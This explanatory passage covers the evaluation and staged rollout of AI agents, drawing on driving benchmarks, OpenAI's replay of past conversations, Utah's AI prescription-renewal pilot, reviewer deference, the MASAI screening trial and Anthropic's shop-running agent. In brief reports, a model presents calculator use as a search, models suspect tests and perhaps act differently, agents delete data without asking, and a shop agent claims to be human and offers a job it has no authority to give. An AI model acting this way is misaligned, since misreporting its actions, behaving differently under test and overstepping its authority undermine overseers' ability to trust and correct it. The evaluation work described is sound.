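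Later research confirmed the problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in 2023 between the usual open-loop errors and closed-loop driving. In a competition that year, the top open-loop entry drove poorly in simulation. Another team matched the best open-loop results with a simple program that used only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. It scored well because human drivers usually continue at roughly their current speed.

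Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven newer systems and again found no significant correlation between closeness to recorded human routes and driving score in simulation. UniAD stayed closest to the human routes but had the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best score, 65.9, even though its distance from the human routes was 26% larger than UniAD's.

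Recorded drives predict performance much better when the score measures safety and progress instead of resemblance to the human driver. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, checks whether a car following the planned route would hit something, leave the road or make progress toward its destination. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between NAVSIM scores and scores in simulated driving was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Eight systems is a small sample, and a simulator only approximates real traffic.

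The two rankings still differed. A system called SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight, came third on the recorded drives but fifth in simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, found a similar trade-off between two systems with almost equal overall scores in simulation. One drove more aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. Recorded drives could not have shown this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

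An accounts department can apply the same lesson by scoring each of the agent's actions on what it would have caused, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or a valid invoice missing its due date, and ignoring whether the clerk did the same thing. The department should also be suspicious of an agent that asks a question about every second invoice. This looks careful in a shadow deployment, where nobody has to answer the questions and no supplier waits for the money.

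*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats even the newer scores from recordings as a proxy for interactive driving. It recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in a simulation that responds to the car's actions. An office agent could likewise be tested in a shadow deployment, to see how it handles the real mix of cases, and in a simulated workplace where suppliers reply, to see what happens after it acts.

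### Replaying past conversations

AI developers have a related problem when they replace one model with another and want to know how the new one will behave. OpenAI takes conversations people had with the old model and replays them with the new one, a method it calls deployment simulation. This differs from a shadow deployment because it uses past cases, not live ones, and because OpenAI uses it mainly to look for misconduct rather than to measure how well a model does a job.

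In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the rates.

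OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, for example, a prediction off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times out of 13. A test made of deliberately difficult prompts was right 7 times out of 13.

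The simpler forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average accuracy by the researchers' chosen measure was no better. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody knows before the release which ones they will be.

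The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A company running an agent in shadow should therefore give it the same tools and settings it will have in the job.

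One advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely take them for tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all conventional tests.

Recorded tool responses may no longer apply once the new agent acts differently from the old one. Replaying only the next reply avoids most of this problem, but an agent may use hundreds of tools within a single reply. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tool's response whenever the new agent did something the old one had not. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time and examples of past tool responses. When a judge was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the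 second model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

A simulated supplier can send a believable reply that the real supplier would never have sent, so a company should compare some simulated replies with what its suppliers actually do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitoring model flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and 73 from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's character from flags on everyday tasks. The counts do support the narrower claim that Astra overstepped less often than Sol on this kind of work.

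Even that claim needs some caution, because Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this check can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so.

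When a supplier updates the model behind a company's agent, the company can use replay to test the new version on last month's invoices before switching. Its own recent cases are likely to be the best test material. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on recent ChatGPT conversations, and by 2.44 when based on public ones from 2023 and 2024.

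## Staged rollouts

Once an agent's decisions take effect, its mistakes affect suppliers and patients. The conditions for each stage of a rollout must therefore limit harm as well as measure performance.

### Three ways to widen an agent's authority

A company can reduce its supervision of an agent in stages while keeping the agent's work the same. At first, a clerk approves each of the agent's payments before it leaves the bank. Later, the agent pays on its own and the clerk checks a random sample the next day. In the end, the clerk sees only invoices that the agent is unsure about or that trip a fixed rule, such as one that flags any payment to a new bank account.

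A company can also give the agent a randomly chosen share of the invoices and raise that share from 1% to 10%, then to half. The agent handles the full mix of work from the first day, including hard cases, but at first it handles too few invoices for its mistakes to cost much.

The company can instead widen the kinds of cases the agent handles, for example from small invoices to large ones. This keeps expensive cases away from an unproven agent, but each new kind needs its own trial.

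Reducing supervision is the rollout step that removes the most protection, and companies have a strong reason to rush it because reviewing agents' work takes so much staff time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

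### What permits a step and what reverses it

For an accounts department that reduces supervision in steps, the conditions might look like this:

| Stage | What the company measures | What permits the next stage | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves every payment | The agent's accuracy before corrections, and the share of its errors the clerk catches | The lower confidence bound on the agent's own accuracy meets the target | A severe error stops the rollout until somebody has found the cause |
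| Clerk checks a sample afterwards | Errors in the sample and what they cost | Errors stay below the limit for long enough to include a year-end rush | Too many errors in one sample, or one severe error |
| Clerk sees exceptions only | The share of true exceptions that reach the clerk, and errors in a small sample of the other invoices | None, as this is the last stage | Missed exceptions, a new model or wider permissions |

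The first stage has to measure the agent's accuracy before the clerk corrects its work, because the combined reliability of the agent and clerk will change once the clerk stops checking most payments. In the last stage, the clerk still needs to check a random sample of the invoices the agent didn't flag. An agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a routine one won't flag it, so a clerk who checks only flagged invoices would miss the forgery.

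The company should also decide in advance how many errors are too many, because a manager who has already moved the clerks to other work will be tempted to dismiss a high count as bad luck. If the company accepts a 2% error rate and checks 100 random payments a month, it might restore full approval after any month with five or more errors. If the true rate jumps to 8%, this rule has a 91% chance of catching the change in the first month. But an agent that stays at 2% will also trigger it about one month in twenty, with a 47% chance of at least one trigger in a year. Checking another 100 payments before acting would avoid many of these false alarms.

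### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, has been processing prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. State and federal law do not normally let an AI program do this. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

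The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

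The agreement divides the rollout into three phases:

1. A physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to a physician.

The signed agreement for Utah's AI prescription refill program set the threshold for completing the first phase at 250 patients in all, although Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after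 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state must approve each move to phase two.

The new rule is much better because it requires physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each drug group before that group moves to the next stage. Under the old rule, 250 patients renewing blood-pressure tablets could have opened the way for antidepressants and blood thinners. The original list of about 190 drugs had at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has moved on. Even so, a group could get through 250 cases without a serious error when the true rate is about one in 80.

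The conditions other than the number of cases are vague. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but sets no minimum for any of these. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, though the agreement does not specify what would move it back a phase.

Utah's newer pilots have firmer rules. In one, Nolla Health diagnoses and treats mild acne. At first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stop" (a condition that must send the patient to a person). A severe adverse event forces an immediate return to full physician review. Another company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. Its hard stops include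 pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### Two rates of agreement in the Utah pilot

Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a comparison of its AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The two sets of treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the system got worse.

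The urgent-care study tested whether the AI and a clinician would treat a new complaint in a similar way. Their leading diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. They disagreed about the diagnosis in the other 95 cases but about the treatment in only four cases, so in more than 90 cases they gave different diagnoses and still chose matching plans. This can be sensible, since many minor illnesses call for the same advice, but it also makes matching plans a fairly easy test. The study did not cover renewals, which require different checks from a new complaint. For example, somebody needs to notice when a patient who has taken the same heart drug for six years is overdue for a blood test.

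The 91% covers only requests that the AI recommended approving. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the others overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would have accepted about 655 of 720 recommended renewals and 193 of 280 referrals, or 85% of the AI's decisions overall. The 85% is also a poor summary, because a wrong renewal could injure a patient, while an unnecessary referral takes some of their time.

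The first physician accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed those objections and rejected about two-thirds of them, so at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. This may show that many of the objections were matters of taste. But reviewing only the objections can raise the agreement rate and never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals. The choice of measure matters for the rollout because Utah's newer pilots require 95%, which 97% would meet and 91% would not.

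The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests after seeing which referrals physicians thought were too cautious. The company has an interest in reaching phase two, so the state needs the independent review it has started.

Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the record wouldn't mention it, and the physician might reasonably approve the renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, lists better requirements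 on health records among the changes to the pilot.

According to the same slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for work on which good doctors disagree, as long as the reviewers formed their opinions independently.

### The medical board's call for a halt

Doctors objected to the pilot before these results appeared. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum that criticised the limited evidence from before launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The article also pointed out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, a part of the role that a study of renewal decisions would miss.

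On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned about the pilot only after it went live, and were concerned that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state also said that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that it could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to look at the figures on agreement and escalation as they arrived, and the state and the board later set up a joint working group.

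The reply is a good argument against stopping phase one, but the board was also worried about phase two, when patients would receive medicines before any physician had looked at the case. The evidence for moving to phase two comes from the phase-one reviews, so its reliability depends on how carefully physicians check the AI's recommendations. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

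The safety record is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team had attacked the system and found weaknesses, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, such as patients missing fewer doses.

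Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had begun removing drugs from its list, and it has now removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The wider programme expanded in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, covers pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state's list also includes Expect Fitness, which offers physiotherapy exercises. Doctronic's first 12-month term also ended in October. Renewal is not automatic, so the state has to decide whether to continue.

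### Whether a reviewer's approval is evidence

A rollout that starts with human approval relies on reviewers to disagree when the agent is wrong. If reviewers tend to accept whatever the agent proposes, a high approval rate partly reflects that tendency, not just the quality of the agent's work.

In October 2026, Anthropic published the results of its randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative was working, and to recommend expanding or ending it. Each analyst had to make four decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost.

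In an experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

A coin flip decided which of two options the agent supported, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

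When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to find out how much they defer to an agent.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent leaned towards one recommendation, analysts were 17 points more likely to make it, but this difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). The agent's leanings on all five questions together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis, and they registered their main plan only after 17 participants had started.

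Following the agent was not an error in this trial, because both options were reasonable. The analysts may have saved their attention for things that mattered more. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Working with the agent may well have been better even for analysts who deferred to it.

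The result still seriously weakens approval as evidence. Two agents with opposite views would each have received about 86% approval from these analysts, so no one could have used the approval rate to tell which agent had the better judgement.

Expertise may protect reviewers more on tasks where an answer can be wrong. In the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less. The study is small, but it suggests that a company shouldn't judge reviewers by the number of cases they get through.

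Utah's physicians questioned 9% of the AI's renewals and thought nearly a third of its referrals unnecessary, so they were not approving everything. They may still have deferred to the AI in some cases, and how often matters. If they accepted half of the recommended renewals without much thought and examined the other half properly, an overall approval rate of 91% would mean that they approved only 82% of the renewals they examined (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91). Nobody can tell from the published figure whether this is closer to the truth than proper examination of every renewal.

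### Planted errors and independent second reviews

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch the agent's mistakes by planting errors. It takes some finished cases, changes the agent's output to something certainly wrong, such as a recommendation to pay a bill twice, and mixes these cases into the reviewers' queue. The reviewers know that planted errors exist but not where they are, and the software cancels any they approve, so no money leaves the company.

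The results also help to estimate how many of the agent's own errors got through. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and find 60 real ones in the same month. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the agent made about

60 / 0.75 = 80 errors,

so about 20 reached suppliers. The assumption is often too generous. It is easy to invent an invoice with an absurd total and hard to invent one that resembles the agent's subtler mistakes. The best material is therefore errors the agent has already made, with the names and amounts changed.

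Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who know they may be tested probably pay more attention. This helps while the company keeps planting errors, but if it stops, the earlier catch rate no longer applies. Planted errors are also most useful where the correct answer is clear, so they would have revealed little about the choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar.

For judgement calls, a company needs an independent second review. Another person decides a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approved cases as well as disputed ones. If first reviewers approve 91% of the agent's recommendations but second reviewers reach the same decision as the agent only 75% of the time, much of the difference is likely to come from first reviewers deferring to the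 agent. Some of it may come from reasonable people deciding differently, so the company should also measure how often two independent reviewers agree with each other.

Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers can also show roughly how many errors both missed. If the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's, the second has found 60% of the errors the first found. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is about 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to find, because both reviewers will miss the same ones.

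A company can also set up an agent so that users are less likely to defer to it. The researchers in the Anthropic trial suggest that the agent could present the strongest case for both options, or ask what the user thinks before giving its own view. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) proposes instructing an agent to list the choices it made and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. These changes are easy to try, but a company would need planted errors or second reviews to find out whether they work.

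### What a randomised control group adds

Even good measurements of the reviewers don't show whether patients or suppliers do better under the new arrangement. Suppose duplicate payments fall by a third in the three months after a company installs an agent. The agent may have caused the drop, or the largest supplier may have fixed its billing software in the same month. The company can separate these effects by randomly assigning some invoices to the clerks throughout the rollout. Any change in the suppliers' behaviour then affects both groups of invoices equally.

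The Swedish MASAI trial tested a partial handover in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to the usual mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026). The AI scored images, so it was not an agent in the full sense, but it took over a defined part of a professional role.

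The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave radiologists decision support while they read. A radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI replaced the second reader only for those it scored below 10.

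The researchers analysed the trial in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that in the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so they treated it as evidence that detection had not declined. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, cover 105,915 women:

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
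|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. If that figure counts individual readings, about 12% of mammograms in the AI group still had two readers. Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval 9% to 51%).

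Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best available measure of what radiologists missed, although some are new tumours that grew quickly. The AI group had 12% fewer, with about 82 women affected compared with 93 in the other group. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more, so the result does not establish the reduction due to AI that ecancer describes. The trial's formal finding was that the rate of interval cancers with AI was within the non-inferiority margin (HealthDay, 2026).

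The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret, because there were roughly 75 more of them in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 75 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by a similar number. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would not help the women. However, AusDoc reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, which makes it less likely that the extra detections were all harmless tumours.

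MASAI could measure these outcomes because the readings determined what happened to each woman. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, was closer to a shadow deployment. Radiologists read each woman's images without seeing the AI's result, and the researchers compared different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer, which was within the study's margin. Hiding the AI's result let the study measure the AI's performance separately, but not how radiologists behave when they can see its score, whereas MASAI's figures include any deference to the AI.

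A randomised trial takes years if its main outcome takes years to appear. MASAI's final results were published more than four years after the trial began, and by then the software it used, Transpara 1.7, had been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the two versions were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This suggests that the update did no harm, but a hospital that installs version 2.1 is relying partly on evidence about version 1.7.

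An accounts department learns its outcomes sooner and can build a control group into the rollout. Suppose clerks and agent each make errors on 6% of invoices, and the company will accept an agent that is at most one percentage point worse. With groups of equal size, the company needs to check about 7,000 invoices from each to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10,000 invoices a month, this takes about six weeks if the agent gets half of them, but almost four months if it gets a tenth. A small initial share limits the damage a bad agent can do but slows the comparison, so a company can begin with a tenth while it watches for gross failures, then move to half for the comparison.

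A company handing invoice processing to an agent in stages should usually assign whole suppliers, rather than single invoices, to the agent or the clerks. Otherwise, if the agent wrongly rejects one bill and a clerk sorts out the complaint while handling the same supplier's next bill, the clerk will look slow because of the agent's mistake. Assigning by supplier prevents this, but invoices from one supplier resemble each other, so the company will need more of them to reach the same certainty.

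## Probation in the role

In a staged rollout, the company chooses which work reaches the agent. On probation, the agent has to deal with everything the post brings.

### What only the whole role contains

Some consequences of a clerk's work take months to appear. A supplier that is repeatedly paid three days late may never complain, but may quote higher prices when the contract is up for renewal. If an agent books repairs as equipment purchases, the mistake may surface only when auditors review the year's accounts. A rollout stage that ends after a few hundred correct invoices will be over long before such problems appear.

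Probation also includes work that nobody listed. For example, a sales manager asks the clerk to hold back a payment for a day while she negotiates, or a new colleague wants to know why the company has two accounts with the same courier. Companies often find out about this work only after the clerk leaves.

Colleagues adapt to the agent too. If buyers start writing clearer purchase orders because the agent mishandles vague ones, part of the rise in its accuracy will come from their extra work. Unless the company counts the time colleagues spend answering, correcting and working around the agent, it will underestimate the agent's cost.

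### Designing the probation

Probation should cover the slowest regular event in the job, plus the time it takes to see the results. For the accounts clerk, that means at least one quarter-end and another month for suppliers' statements to arrive, so four months is a reasonable minimum. If those months miss the year-end rush, the company can bring back the extra monitoring for it.

Before probation starts, the company writes down what it will measure and which results it will accept. For this role, the measures might be the share of payments with an error, the share that arrive late, the money lost to errors, and the hours colleagues spend on the agent.

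Somebody then checks a random sample of finished work every day, starting from the original documents. The sample has to include cases where the agent did nothing, such as invoices it rejected and emails it left unanswered, because a sample of payments would miss any invoice it wrongly rejected. Very large payments seldom turn up in a small sample, so the company should check all of them.

One named manager receives the results and the complaints, and can suspend the agent without anyone else's approval. The person who proposed the handover is a poor choice for this role because they have a reason to explain away bad results.

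The company also sets the grounds for removal. Some are immediate, such as paying an account that nobody has verified, using access the job does not require, or reporting work as done when it isn't. Others build up gradually, such as a high rate of ordinary errors. The company should also go back to approving every payment if its own monitoring lapses, because an agent that works for two weeks while nobody checks the sample is in effect no longer on probation.

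### Checking results as they arrive

If the agent is unfit, the company wants to find out before the four months are up. A sequential test lets the company check each result as it arrives and stop as soon as the evidence clearly favours "fit" or "unfit". The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War.

Suppose the company would call an agent fit if it makes errors on 2% of invoices and unfit if it makes errors on 6%. An error is three times as likely from the unfit agent (0.06 / 0.02 = 3). A correct invoice is slightly less likely from the unfit agent (0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.959). Multiplying these numbers together as the results come in gives a running ratio:

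ratio = 3^(errors) × 0.959^(correct invoices).

The ratio measures how much more likely the results so far would be from an unfit agent than from a fit one. If the company accepts a 5% risk of removing a fit agent and a 5% risk of confirming an unfit one, it removes the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and confirms it when the ratio falls to 1/19. In practice, the checker can use a table:

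| Errors so far | Remove if the agent reaches this count by invoice | Confirm if the count is still this low at invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 71 |
| 1 | – | 99 |
| 2 | – | 126 |
| 3 | 11 | 153 |
| 4 | 38 | 181 |
| 5 | 66 | 208 |

Between the two limits, the company keeps checking. On average, the test takes about 145 invoices for an agent with a 2% error rate and about 110 for one with 6%, while a test with a fixed number of invoices would need about 240 to keep both risks at 5%. But for an agent with a 3.7% error rate, the test takes over 200 invoices on average and sometimes far more, so the company should set a maximum and decide beforehand what it will do if the test reaches it.

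At 20 checks a day, a good agent will pass in under two weeks. Passing settles only the question of its ordinary error rate, so the probation continues and the company restarts the test from a ratio of 1, in case the agent gets worse. But four months would contain about 11 rounds, and a 5% risk in each gives a fit agent a 43% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43). Failing a later round is therefore a reason to restore full approval and look for the cause, but the company should dismiss the agent only if it also fails a second test.

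Many managers would instead run an ordinary significance test every Friday and stop when the result was significant. At the usual 5% level, such a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between an agent and clerks who are equally good, but only if the company looks once, at a sample size it chose in advance. Each extra look adds another chance of a false result, and the manager stops as soon as one appears. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the risk of a false result rises to 14% with five evenly spaced looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a false result is certain eventually.

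Wald's ratio avoids this problem because a fit agent has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever pushing it to 19, however often the company looks. Any series of results that does so is at least 19 times as likely from an unfit agent as from a fit one, and an unfit agent's chance of producing such a series is at most 100%.

### An agent that ran a shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge when the agent asked.

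The agent did some parts of the job well, such as finding suppliers for unusual products and refusing orders for harmful ones. But it lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

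Other failures would have been hard to catch in a short trial. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A trial that ended on the day of the announcement would have recorded the problem as solved. From 31 March to 1 April, the agent claimed to be a person, promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to the company's security team. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

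In a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. They also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks then largely disappeared, and the business grew to three cities.

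A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once and had no comparison shop. Anthropic notes that the customers, its own staff, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the figures even if the agent had stayed the same. The agents also still needed people to step in. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When somebody reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that person as a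 guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ anyone.

The agent's record in one office was also a poor guide to its performance in another. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the shop in their own newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt. A company that moves an agent to a new branch should therefore expect some of the old evidence not to apply there.

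*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés. At its café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff said the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

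Luna, the agent at the store in San Francisco, had a longer test of managing people. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Anthropic's current models. It wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. One of the lab's founders thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The store had not made a profit by August 2026. Andon Labs formally employs the staff on guaranteed pay, so the experiment does not put their wages at risk. Other employers could copy this protection.

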